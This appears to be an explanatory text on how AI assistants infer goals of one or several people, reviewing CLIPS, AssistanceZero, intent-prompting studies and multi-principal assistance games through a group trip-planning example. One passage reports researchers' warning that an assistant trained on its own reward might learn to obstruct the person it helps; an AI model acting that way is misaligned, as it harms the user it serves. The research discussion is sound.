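The person's words enter through a language model. For each joint plan, CLIPS takes the next noteworthy actions, such as picking up a key or unlocking a door, and forms short commands from up to three of them. The language model then estimates how likely someone would be to phrase each command in the words the person used. Adding up over the commands c gives the probability of the utterance u under the plan:

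P(u | s, π) = Σ_c P(u | c) · P(c | s, π).

The language model only has to predict how a given command would be phrased in English, not infer the goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used older models without instruction training for this, because instruction training can make a model's probabilities overconfident.

CLIPS then applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each goal and plan by the probability of the person's words and movements given that goal and plan, then rescales the results to add up to one. In the puzzle with three red keys, the words and movements suggest that the person wants the yellow gem and so needs the key for it.

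Finally, the robot chooses the action with the least expected cost,

a^r* = argmin over a^r of Σ_i w_i · Q_i(s, a^h, a^r),

where w_i is the probability of goal and plan i. This can differ from betting on the likeliest goal. In another puzzle the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, and there are two. One of them leads to both the blue and the green gem, so the robot opens that one and doesn't need to know which gem she wants.

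Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried a version that picked one goal at random, weighted by probability, and planned only for that goal. This version sometimes put another likely gem out of reach. But in the one gem puzzle where CLIPS inferred the wrong goal, it sometimes helped, while the least-cost rule failed.

### Why the assistant's own actions are not evidence

An onlooker who watches the person and the robot can learn about the person's goal from both. The robot can't learn about it from its own actions, because those came from its own decisions and not from the person's plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe how a robot that made this mistake after standing still might treat its stillness as part of the joint plan, conclude that the person needs no help with her goal, and keep standing still.

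CLIPS avoids this error by changing one term in the update. An onlooker multiplies by the probability of both players' actions, P(a^h, a^r | s, π), while CLIPS multiplies by the probability of the person's action alone, P(a^h | s, π). In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, the robot's actions are written do(a^r), which marks them as set from outside the process the robot is trying to understand.

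A chat assistant could make the same mistake in two ways. After an hour without posting, it could take its own silence as a sign that nobody wants anything. Or it could post three hotels in Vienna, see Vienna mentioned often in the thread, and conclude that the group is leaning towards Vienna. Replies to the assistant's message are still evidence, but the assistant has to account for how its message influenced them. If Ana writes "Vienna looks nice too", that is weaker evidence of what she wants if the assistant mentioned Vienna first than if she did.

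### How well CLIPS worked

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 gem puzzles and on 25 problems in VirtualHome, a simulated household with 6 to 12 possible goals per scenario. In one household problem the person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to infer that she wants three of each.

The researchers compared CLIPS with a version that used only the person's words and another that used only her actions. A third baseline, the literal listener, interpreted the instruction without considering the person's goal. For the gem puzzles, they also gave the rules and a picture to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that accepts images, and had 100 people in the United States judge 15 puzzles each. In the table, "goal" is the average probability a method gave to the true goal, and "help" is the share of its selected actions that were among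 the best.

| Method | Gems: goal | Gems: help | Household: goal | Household: help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Literal listener (efficient version for gems) | – | 0.65 | – | 0.64 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – | – |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – | – |

No method could reach 1.00 for the goal, because some puzzles leave several gems equally plausible. The plans took between 1.26 and 1.68 times as long with the baseline assistants as with CLIPS. CLIPS's judgments about the goal had a correlation of 0.93 with the average human rating, higher than the 0.85 of a typical participant.

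Neither words nor actions alone came close to the 0.74 reached by combining them. In a group chat, the assistant sees mostly words, plus the occasional reaction or shared link, so its evidence is similar to that in the words-only row. However, the words in these tests were requests addressed to the assistant.

The tests also suited the method. The assistant helped a simulated person who followed a joint plan, which is how CLIPS models people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose by hand which actions were worth mentioning and tuned the planner for each setting. GPT-4V's low scores are weak evidence about language models in general, because it often misread the picture, naming objects that weren't there and missing which doors blocked which gems.

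CLIPS also can't ask questions. Its least-cost rule compares actions as if the goal would become clear right after the next one, so asking never appears worthwhile. This approximation loses one of the main attractions of the assistance game. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose planning that accounts for future information, which would let an assistant ask for clarification.

### The update for Ana

The same arithmetic works for Ana's sentence, "Lisbon looks lovely, though the flights are long." Suppose the assistant considers three possibilities for her goal: Lisbon suits her, she wants something cheaper, or she must be home by Friday evening. The numbers below are illustrative. The likelihoods are for any mild remark about long flights, so they are higher than the earlier ones, which were for her exact words.

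| Possible goal | Prior | Likelihood of the remark | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lisbon suits me" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| "Cheaper" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| "Home by Friday" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.52 |

The products add up to 0.23, and dividing each by 0.23 gives the posterior. Being home by Friday is now the most likely goal, although it was the least likely before Ana wrote anything. The assistant would still be wrong almost half the time if it assumed that this was her goal.

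The remark is six times as likely under "home by Friday" as under "Lisbon suits me", whatever the prior. The conclusion still depends heavily on the prior, as the next table shows. Each triple gives the probabilities in the same order as above.

| What the assistant knew beforehand | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.22, 0.26, 0.52 |
| Ana stayed late after the last two meetings | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.41, 0.24, 0.35 |
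| Ana has twice turned down plans for a Friday evening | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.08, 0.11, 0.81 |

With the second prior, the assistant's best guess is that Lisbon suits her. CLIPS used equal priors for all goals, which is reasonable when the goals are gems scattered around a grid. Equal priors would be a strong assumption about a colleague's weekend, because they would make a hidden Friday commitment as likely as her simply being happy with Lisbon.

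The assistant updates on each further message in the same way, using the old posterior as the new prior. Suppose somebody posts the Lisbon flight times and Ana asks, "Is there anything earlier?" If she would ask this 50% of the time when she has to be home by Friday and 5% of the time otherwise, the probability of "home by Friday" rises from 0.52 to 0.92. The assistant has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If Ana just repeats that the flights are long, she adds little new evidence, and multiplying by the same likelihoods again would make the assistant far too confident.

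The least-cost rule can sometimes identify a good action despite this uncertainty. Ben has asked for hotels in Lisbon, and the assistant could add a line with the return times from both cities. Suppose the line wastes one point's worth of the group's attention if Ana doesn't need to be home by Friday, and is worth eight points if she does. If the probability that she does is 0.52, the line's expected benefit is 3.7 points. At 0.35, the benefit is still 2.2 points, even though "home by Friday" is no longer the most likely goal. The line is a good choice under more than one belief about Ana, like the red door that leads to two gems.

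Finding the likelihoods is the hard part. In the gem puzzle, CLIPS can calculate how much effort each action takes, and it models speech as a summary of the speaker's plan. Ana's sentence doesn't summarize a plan or ask the assistant for anything. A developer could have a language model estimate how often someone with each goal would write it, but the estimate would again depend on the model's assumption about how tactful Ana is.

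### Learning to assist by playing

CLIPS considers every possible goal in turn, which is feasible for four gems or a dozen ways to lay a table. AssistanceZero, an algorithm developed by Laidlaw and colleagues, handles more than 10^400 possible goals. In its setting, which is based on the building game Minecraft, a person builds a house in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The person and the assistant both gain one point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose one for each mistake.

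Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard algorithm that learns from trial and error. At the start of training the assistant had no information about the houses, so most of its blocks were wrong and lost points, and it learned to build almost nothing. Three adjusted versions did little better, and the best contributed 7% of the house. Two of these rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might earn more reward by keeping the person from building. A chat assistant trained in a similar way might learn to stay silent simply because its first interventions went badly.

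AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on it. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can simulate a game because it has the rules and can determine who won. In an assistance game, the value of a move depends on the hidden goal, and what happens next depends on the person. AssistanceZero's network therefore predicts which type of block belongs at each location in the finished house and what the person will do next. It also predicts which moves are promising and how many points will follow. The search uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves, and training adjusts the network towards the moves that the search favoured.

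With a simulated person, the trained assistant built 27% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search after training, so its advantage didn't come from extra computation during the game.

The simulated person had to be designed as carefully as the assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human builders. Models that only maximized reward built much faster than people and predicted people's actions poorly. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted actions well but finished less of the house than people did. Models that combined imitation with search came close to people on both measures and generally produced the best assistants.

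Laidlaw and colleagues used one of these combined models to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants trained roughly as developers train language models. One predicted the builder's next actions and carried them out when it was confident, much like autocomplete. The other received further training to imitate an expert helper. These two assistants built 2% and 3% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26%. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test an assistant trained on human ratings, partly because a single move in Minecraft is hard to rate on its own.

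Real players then built the same house alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. If a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero removed others that were wrong in the same way.

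Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to apply the approach to chat but haven't tested it there. Messages would be the actions, and a written task description would replace the blueprint. One language model would play the person, and another would judge whether the conversation had completed the task. Such training would have the weakness of simulated participants, who leave fewer things unclear than people do. Corrections would also be less useful, because Ana can't take back a disclosure about her Friday the way a builder can break a misplaced block.

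### Stating the intent first

Developers can also skip the planner and the training, and prompt a language model to write down what the user probably wants before it answers. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a small simulated town. Anyone can see where the inhabitants are and what they are doing, but an assistant needs a tool to look up their availability, mood, beliefs and unspoken goals. When a user asks "where is Lin Wei?", the assistant first writes down the literal question and some possible implicit ones, such as whether she is free to chat. It then scores the gap between them from 0 to 1, and the score limits how many lookups it may make before answering. Here the score is 0.6, which allows three lookups. The assistant stops after two, having found that Lin Wei is busy.

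Li and colleagues ran 100 such questions three times each and had a language model score, from 0 to 1, how well each answer covered the hidden need. Assistants with the intent step averaged 0.804, those with the same tools but no intent step averaged 0.733, and those without tools averaged 0.223. The intent step raised scores most on questions about availability, by 0.29. It lowered them by 0.09 on questions where the user had a hidden goal, which are the closest match to Ana's case.

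Most of the benefit seems to come from permission to look things up. When Li and colleagues kept the limit on lookups but dropped the suggestions about which tools to use, the score rose to 0.827. Questions with higher gap scores tended to benefit less from a lookup, so the gap score was a poor guide to how much a lookup would help. In a pilot with 25 questions, the gain almost disappeared when the prompt had no worked examples.

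Answers written with the intent step were nearly twice as long as those written without it, and human raters found them less accurate. GPT-4o mini both wrote and graded the answers in the main test, though the gain also appeared with two other models. The measure would be a problem in a group chat because an assistant would score higher for telling one person about another's private state, which Ana wants to avoid.

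*RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea on models that plan robots' actions from pictures and found no consistent gain. The benchmark pairs explicit instructions with implicit ones, such as "I'm thirsty" in place of a request for a drink. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest model score on explicit instructions, 79.9, but scored 61.4 on the implicit versions. People scored about the same on both, at 59.9 and 61.1.

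Luo and colleagues tested whether prompting could close this gap. They told three models to infer the person's intent, then the relevant objects, then the desired outcome, before answering each of 100 implicit cases. The table shows the change in score, in points out of 100.

| Model | Planning (61 cases) | Yes-or-no checks on a step (39 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +1.6 | +5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0 | −5.1 |
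| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −3.1 | +5.1 |

A change of 5.1 points in the last column is two answers out of 39. In most of the planning cases, the score didn't change. An earlier version of the prompt produced large differences, but only because it made the models end with a single action, which cut off longer plans and spoiled yes-or-no answers. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models have real difficulty connecting indirect requests to the scene, and that training should change to address it.

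The results most likely differ because AURA's intent step brought in new information, while RoboBench's only added more reasoning about the same picture. Li and colleagues' other tests support this explanation, because their method gave no benefit when the hidden facts were already in the prompt or when no tool could retrieve them.

Other differences may matter too. Li and colleagues used small models and gave them worked examples, while Luo and colleagues used leading models that may infer intent without a reminder. Luo and colleagues leave open whether weaker models would benefit from one. AURA gave credit for mentioning the hidden need, whereas most RoboBench cases required a workable plan. Luo and colleagues also had only 61 planning cases, so they could have missed a small gain. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

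Writing "she may need to be home early" would probably help Ana's assistant only if it led the assistant to check the return times.

### When nobody can list the goals

The list of Ana's three possible goals was invented, and the result depended heavily on it. The list left out the possibility that she dislikes long flights. Suppose the assistant adds this as a fourth goal with a prior of 0.2, scales the other priors down to make room, and gives the remark the same likelihood of 0.6 under it. The posterior for "home by Friday" falls from 0.52 to 0.32, and the new goal becomes the most probable at 0.39. A goal that isn't on the list has a probability of zero, and no later message can raise it. The assistant also can't tell from the listed probabilities that a goal is missing, because they always add up to one.

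AssistanceZero can handle its 10^400 goals because they all have the same form. Every house is a choice of block type at each location in a grid, so the network can make a separate prediction for each location. People's goals in a conversation have no such shared structure. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) keeps inverse planning but does without a complete list of possible goals. A quick process generates candidate goals from what the observer sees, and slower Bayesian inference then filters out those that explain the behaviour badly. The inference has to consider only a few candidates, but it can't recover a goal that the first process didn't generate.

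Goals also change during a conversation, but the standard assistance game keeps θ fixed. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who wants to buy ingredients for a cake, then specifies vanilla for twelve people, and adds "no dairy" only after the assistant asks a question. They replace the single θ with a set of plain-language goals, and the set can grow and shrink. The reward is the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied. They acknowledge that exact inference is intractable in this version of the game.

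The practical method, GOOD, uses a language model for every step. After each round of dialogue, the model proposes new sets of goals, including plausible ones that the person hasn't stated, and removes those that no longer seem likely. In one version, the model then compares the remaining sets in pairs. The more likely set gains two wins, and the other gains two losses. If the sets are equally likely, each gains one win, and if both are unlikely, each gains one loss. The assistant acts on the sets with a high and stable share of wins. It also receives the less likely sets so that it can ask about them.

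A share of wins isn't a posterior probability. If "home by Friday" beats two alternatives and loses to one, its share is 0.67 whether it won narrowly or overwhelmingly. The share therefore can't be used directly in an expected-cost calculation like the one about the return times.

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, household robotics and coding, and reported that it served users' goals better than assistants that didn't track goals explicitly. The users were simulated, and a language model did most of the judging, with some checks by people. Ma and colleagues don't claim that the method is optimal or that its estimates settle on the right goals.

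The cake buyer probably wanted "no dairy" before the assistant asked, but Chloe hasn't yet formed a goal for the meeting. GOOD would still propose possible goals for her and rank one highest, although no ranking could be right on Monday, when she has no goal to infer.

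## Inferring a goal that the group shares

CLIPS estimates what one person wants from her words and movements. If the members of a group share a goal, an observer can infer it from everyone's words and movements combined. Pooling evidence is attractive in a group chat, where each person may write only a sentence or two about what matters to them. But a model that assumes a shared goal can't detect that the members want different things.

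### One plan for the whole team

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of gem puzzle as CLIPS, but with an onlooker who watches both the person and the robot and has to work out which gem the team is trying to get.

A full account would be very complicated. The onlooker would have to represent what the robot believes about the goal, how the person chooses her words to inform the robot, and how the robot allows for that choice. Ying and colleagues avoid all this by treating the pair as one "group agent" with a single goal g and a single joint plan π_g. The probability of each goal is then

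P(g | u, c, a_1, a_2) ∝ P(g) · P(u, c | π_g) · Π_t P(a_1,t | π_g) · P(a_2,t | π_g).

Here u is an instruction that the person gives at the start, c records whether she gave one, and a_1,t and a_2,t are the moves of the person and the robot at step t. Each gem starts with a probability of one quarter. A gem becomes more probable when the joint plan for reaching it makes the instruction and both players' moves likely. GPT-3 supplies the probability of the instruction's wording.

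The term c lets silence count as evidence. Ying and colleagues assume that a person whose plan requires the robot's help will ask for it 95% of the time, so her silence makes it less likely that she wants a gem she can't reach alone. Under the same rule, Chloe's silence in a group chat would count as strong evidence that she needs nothing from the others.

Ying and colleagues admit that the model is odd, because if both players already share the plan, the person has no reason to announce it. They defend it as an approximation that takes little computation and that an onlooker might reasonably use. They also connect it to a theory called "Imagined We", in which each teammate infers what "we" must want from what "we" have done so far, then acts on that inference. An assistant that used the formula this way would have to leave its own actions out of the inference, as CLIPS does.

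To test the model, Ying and colleagues made 20 animations set in six mazes and showed them to 120 people in the United States. Only half of the participants saw the instruction. At four or five points in each animation, participants selected every gem they thought was likely to be the team's goal. In one animation the person asks, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" She can reach the green gem without help, and the red gem is closer to a red door, so participants and the model favoured the yellow and blue gems before anyone had moved.

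The table shows the average probability given to the true goal.

| | Before any moves | Midway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with the instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Model, with the instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| People, without it | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model, without it | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

The model's probabilities correlated with the average human judgment at 0.965 when the model and the people both had the instruction, and at 0.925 when neither did. Ying and colleagues tuned one setting, the amount of randomness in the players' moves, to fit these judgments, but the correlation stayed high over a wide range of values.

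This is good evidence that people reason in roughly this way about a team that has one goal. Every team in the animations had a single goal, and the participants knew it, so the experiment doesn't show how people judge a team whose members have different goals. Only the person spoke, and only once. Ying and colleagues also noticed that the model could err when behaviour was slightly inefficient, such as when a person stood still for a few extra steps.

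### Uncertainty and disagreement

Inferring a shared goal becomes difficult when two members' messages support different goals. Suppose the assistant considers only two goals the colleagues might share, a cheap trip and a nearby one. Ben writes that Lisbon has the lowest fares, and Ana writes that the flights are long. The table gives illustrative likelihoods for both messages.

| Shared goal | Prior | Ben's words | Ana's words | Product | Posterior |
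|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cheap" | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| "Near" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.5 |

The posterior is the same as the prior, as if neither Ana nor Ben had written anything, so an assistant using this model would conclude that it doesn't know what the group wants. The model loses the evidence that Ben probably wants a cheap trip and Ana probably wants a near one. A separate estimate for each person would keep that evidence, putting Ben at 0.8 for "cheap" and Ana at 0.8 for "near".

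An assistant should respond differently in the two cases. If the colleagues share a goal that the assistant can't identify, any of them, including Ana or Ben, can say what it is. If they disagree, Ben's answer reveals only what Ben wants, and an assistant that acts on it overrules Ana without noticing.

If Ben and Ana each keep making new points of the same kind, the joint model's posterior stays at 0.5 because the two products stay equal. An assistant that allowed for disagreement would eventually detect it. For example, it might start by giving a 10% chance that Ben and Ana want different things, and keep the same likelihoods for each new remark.

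| Remarks from each person | Joint model's probability of "cheap" | Probability that Ben and Ana want different things |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.78 |

After one remark from each person, a shared goal is still more likely than disagreement, because people who want the same thing sometimes write messages that suggest they don't. This conclusion depends on the initial probability of disagreement. If that were 50%, one remark each would raise it to 68%.

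Separate estimates, however, don't use one person's messages as evidence about another's goal. If Ana had also written in favour of low fares, with the same likelihoods as Ben, the joint model would give "cheap" a probability of 0.94, while separate estimates would leave each of them at 0.8. A separate estimate for Chloe, who has written nothing, is just the prior. Pooling the evidence therefore helps when the goal really is shared, particularly when people write little.

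Estimating a separate goal for each person can also take a lot of computation. If each person has four possible goals, three people have 64 possible combinations and ten people have more than a million. Estimating each person's goal independently of the others' avoids this, but it ignores what people reveal about each other, for instance when Ben's reply shows how he understood Ana.

Earlier designers of collaborative software could either ask users to declare their goals so that the system could track them, or have the system recognize each user's plan from their actions. Declared goals would make disagreement easy to spot, but Ana would say in front of the others that any city is fine.

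### Looking for mismatches in a team

A separate estimate for each member might be useful when one member misunderstands a task, as can happen during heart surgery. Near the end of some operations, the team gives the patient protamine to reverse the effect of the blood thinner heparin. A junior anesthesiologist should give protamine in small doses, but one who believes that it goes in all at once, as heparin does, can cause a life-threatening reaction. The surgeon may not see the mistake from behind a sterile drape.

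Seo, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare*, wrote a program to detect this kind of misunderstanding. It estimates a mental model x_i for each member i, meaning how that person understands the task:

P(x_1, …, x_n | data) ∝ Π_i [ P(x_i) · Π_t π_i(a_i,t | s_t, x_i) ].

Here s_t is the state of the operation at step t, a_i,t is what member i did, and π_i is the probability that this member would do it, given x_i. Each member's actions are evidence only about that member's x_i, whereas Ying's formula treats all members' actions as evidence about one goal. The program picks the most probable x_i for each member and raises an alarm if these values differ.

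Seo and colleagues simulated 300 operations, and in 155 of them the anesthesiologist misunderstood the situation. Their program identified 119 of the 155 when the surgeon asked for protamine, before any harm was possible. It could do this because the researchers had assumed that an anesthesiologist with the right understanding talks to the surgeon more often. The program's overall accuracy was 66.3%, which implies about 65 false alarms in the 145 operations without a misunderstanding.

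Seo and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less when lives are at stake. They would matter more in a team channel, where an assistant that wrongly tells three colleagues that they disagree could start an argument.

In a second simulation, one nurse asks another to fetch either sutures or a scalpel, and the program can observe that she made a request but not which item she asked for. It detected 75.9% of misunderstandings within five steps of the request and 98.5% when given the complete sequence. In both simulations, the program had the exact rules that generated everyone's behaviour, which nobody has for Ana.

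Raising an alarm whenever two people's estimates differ would also be too strict for most teams. Ben wants a quiet place to work and Ana wants to be home on Friday evening, and a studio in Vienna would suit them both. Seo, Han and Unhelkar (2023), in *Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning*, therefore ask whether the members' intents are compatible. They measure this by the total reward g(x | s) that the team can expect from situation s if its members hold intents x. Their program, TIC, can recommend a better combination when

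max over x′ of g(x′ | s) − g(x̂ | s) − c > δ,

where x̂ is its estimate of the current intents, c is the cost of interrupting, and δ is a safety margin. The program tolerates a difference that does no harm and intervenes when one is costly enough. It learns how members behave from recordings of earlier attempts, only some of which need labels for what each person intended.

Learning from these recordings is slow if the program considers every combination of intents, because the work per step grows with |X|^(2n), where |X| is the number of possible intents and n is the number of members. Seo and colleagues reduced this to n|X|² by handling members one at a time. For three members with four possible intents, that lowers the figure from 4,096 to 48.

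TIC inferred the members' intents correctly more than 80% of the time in two simulated tasks and about 60% of the time in two others. With suitable settings, its interventions improved the team's performance in all four. However, the simulated members always followed its recommendations.

The trial in *Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) is more informative because it tested people. Socratic is a coach built on TIC. To train it, 40 people played two games, each with a robot partner, and clicked on their intended destination whenever it changed. Other participants then played the same games, 30 with the coach and 30 without, each with a robot partner they could not communicate with.

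In *Movers*, the partners carry three boxes to a truck, and each box takes both of them to lift. Each partner sees only the nearby part of the map, so one can be waiting at the first box while the other waits at the second. In *Flood*, a police car and a fire truck have 30 steps to rescue seven people. It is best for them to split up for some of the sites, but repairing a bridge takes both. The coach sees the whole map. When it infers that the partners' intents don't fit together well, it pauses the game and recommends a destination, which the participant is free to ignore.

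| | With the coach | Without |
|---|---|---|
| *Movers*: 150 minus the steps taken and the interruptions | 90.8 | 78.6 |
| *Flood*: people rescued, out of seven | 6.1 | 5.3 |

Both differences were statistically significant, and the coach interrupted only 3.9 times on average in *Movers* and 2.3 times in *Flood*. Participants rated it 3.81 and 3.28 out of 5 on average, respectively. One complained that a suggestion came too late to be useful.

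The trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from detecting mismatched intents. The coach could see parts of the map that participants couldn't, and the comparison group received no advice. A coach that only announced a good destination from time to time might also have helped. The implications for people who can talk to each other are less clear, since the two partners in *Movers* could have agreed on a box in one sentence if they had been able to talk.

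Seo's method needs a list of possible intents and a score for the whole team, and a group chat provides neither. Seo (2024) acknowledges in *AI-Assisted Human Teamwork* that it is often unrealistic to expect such a list. In *Flood*, everybody agrees that saving seven people is better than saving five, so the best combination of intents follows from the rules. Ana, Ben and Chloe have no agreed score, and writing one would mean deciding how much Ana's Friday is worth in euros.

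### How several wishes become one decision

*Alignment-Process-Outcome* (Li, Zhu and Narechania, 2026) offers an account of how groups reach decisions without an agreed score. The paper is conceptual and includes no experiment, so it is more useful for the distinctions it draws than as a source of facts.

On their account, a participant's implicit intents also include unspoken know-how. The participant makes some of these intents explicit by putting them into words, gestures or pictures that the others can interpret. At each decision point, the group gives the explicit intents different weights, and they collapse into a single "collective intent". The group then moves forward, returns to an earlier option or explores several options at once.

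Information can be lost at each stage. Someone who says "I'm okay with that" may really support the idea or may be complying reluctantly, and you can't tell which from the words alone. Software that compares messages by similarity of meaning can also miss disagreement, because it rates "I support Plan A" and "I oppose Plan A" as close in meaning. An assistant that grouped messages by topic could easily put Ben's and Ana's remarks about flying to Lisbon together and report that flights were a common concern. Li and colleagues propose a representation that records a speaker's stance as well as the content, but they haven't built it.

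The weights given to each person's view matter most in the three colleagues' case. A group may fix them beforehand, through a vote or a hierarchy, or work them out as it goes. Li and colleagues note that ignoring a view gives it a weight of zero. Ana hasn't told anyone about her Friday, so it currently has a weight of zero. If Ben's colleagues usually defer to him, the collective intent could become Lisbon even though two of the three would have been happier in Vienna.

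Collective intent in this sense results from a process, and it can differ from what most members want. An assistant that reads the thread after Ana and Chloe have written "sure" will find plenty of evidence that the group has decided on Lisbon, but it would be wrong to infer that each of them wanted Lisbon.

The joint-goal formula also gives people different weights, though nobody chooses them. It multiplies in every message, so whoever writes most has the most influence on the estimate. In the two-goal example, if Ben makes two separate points about fares and Ana makes one about flights, the probability of "cheap" rises from 0.5 to 0.8, even though Ana wants a near city as much as before.

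### Whose wish it is

Separate estimates help only if the assistant credits each wish to the right person. In Seo's tasks this was easy, because the program could see who made every move. A chat also labels each message with its sender, but the sender may not be the person who has the wish. Ben might write "Chloe would like somewhere warm", or paste in a line from their manager. A meeting transcript might also put Ana's words under Ben's name. Researchers call the task of matching words to whoever said them speaker attribution.

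Suppose Ana's remark about flights in the two-goal example is wrongly attributed to Ben. The assistant then has one remark from Ben in favour of each goal, so its estimate for him falls from 0.8 to 0.5. It has no remarks from Ana, so its estimate for her stays at 0.5. The wrong label has made a disagreement look like two people whose wishes are unclear. This error does not affect the joint model, which with these likelihoods gives the same answer whoever wrote the message.

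A remark's probable meaning also depends on who made it. The earlier illustrative figures rest on the assumption that a blunt person would never hint at a Friday deadline by mentioning long flights. If the assistant thinks Ben is blunt and wrongly attributes the remark to him, it will conclude that he dislikes long flights and stop considering Friday. A private offer to look for shorter flights would then go to Ben, who would have no use for it and might work out who made the remark.

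A more tempting mistake is to attribute one person's wish to the whole group. To avoid naming Ana, an assistant could write "the team would prefer shorter flights." Even if nobody objected and Ana got home on time, the statement would be false and would give one person's wish the weight of three. It could also expose her. If Ben and Chloe both reply that they don't mind the flight, only Ana could have wanted a shorter one.

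People also mistake their own goal for the group's when they write "we". If Ben writes "we want to keep this cheap", he may be reporting an agreement, guessing what the others think, or trying to win them over. The message is good evidence of what Ben wants in all three cases, but of what Ana and Chloe want only in the first. Until they respond, the assistant can safely record it only as Ben's claim about the group.

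## Serving participants who want different things

Even if the assistant has correctly inferred what each colleague wants, it still can't tell which city to recommend. Suppose that by Wednesday Chloe has warmed to Lisbon, and that the three colleagues would score the cities from 0 to 10 as follows. The scores are illustrative.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
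| Lisbon | 2 | 9 | 9 | 20 | 2 |
| Vienna | 8 | 5 | 6 | 19 | 5 |

Lisbon has the higher sum and would also win a vote two to one. Vienna leaves the worst-off colleague better off. Learning more about the three colleagues wouldn't settle which city to choose, because the table already contains everything about their wishes that these rules use. Choosing between the rules is a moral question on which people disagree.

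The scores in the table also depend on an earlier choice about how to treat Ana's need to be home by Friday evening. Giving Lisbon a 2 allows Ben's and Chloe's enjoyment to outweigh that need. An assistant could instead treat it as a limit and rule out Lisbon before adding up any scores.

### Adding up wishes

Adding the scores makes sense only if a point means the same to everyone. If Ana marks strictly, so that one of her points is worth two of Ben's, her scores double to 4 and 16, and Vienna wins by 27 to 22. The assistant couldn't tell from her choices how strictly she marks. That didn't matter when the assistant served only Ana, but her strictness can decide the outcome when it serves three people.

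Multiplying the scores, a rule from bargaining theory, avoids this problem. Vienna wins by 240 to 162, and doubling Ana's scores doubles both products, so Vienna still wins. But anyone can veto a city by scoring it 0, because that makes its product zero.

### Why participants might exaggerate

Ana can benefit from a false score even without a veto. If the assistant adds up the scores, she can report 0 for Lisbon instead of 2, and Vienna, which is worth 8 to her, wins by 19 to 18. If the assistant instead favors the worst-off participant by comparing each city's lowest score, the incentive to lie shifts to Ben, who can report 1 for Vienna so that Lisbon wins by 2 to 1.

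If everyone exaggerates as far as the scale allows, giving 10 to their favourite city and 0 to the other, Lisbon wins by 20 to 10. The scores then work as votes, and Ana gains nothing from her false report.

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, studied this problem by extending the assistance game to several people. Each person i has a private reward function R_i. The assistant watches what everyone does and then chooses its own course of action τ to maximize

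W(R_1(τ), …, R_N(τ)),

where W is a rule for combining rewards, such as their sum or their minimum. In the game with one person, she and the assistant want the same thing, so she has a reason to teach it well. With several people, the assistant pursues the combined reward while each person pursues their own, and a misleading lesson can pay.

Better inference doesn't help much here, because of a theorem the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. If a procedure doesn't involve chance and gives every participant a strategy that is best whatever the others do, it either allows only two outcomes or lets one participant dictate the result. Gibbard later showed that such procedures, when they involve chance, can do little more than choose at random between procedures of these two kinds. Fickinger and colleagues point out that the theorem applies to an assistant that learns from people's behaviour,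 as long as people care little about that behaviour beyond its effect on the assistant.

The theorem does not apply to the choice between Lisbon and Vienna because there are only two possible outcomes. In a majority vote between them, nobody can gain by voting against their favourite. However, the vote ignores how much Ana dislikes Lisbon. Groups in a chat also rarely stick to two options, and the theorem applies as soon as Ben suggests Prague.

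Suppose he does, and the group agrees to choose the city with the most votes and break ties at random. Prague is worth 0.5 to Ana, Vienna 0.4 and Lisbon 0.1. Ben votes for Lisbon, and Chloe has changed her mind and votes for Vienna. If Ana votes honestly for Prague, the result is a three-way tie worth 0.33 to her on average. If she votes for Vienna, Vienna wins and she gets 0.4.

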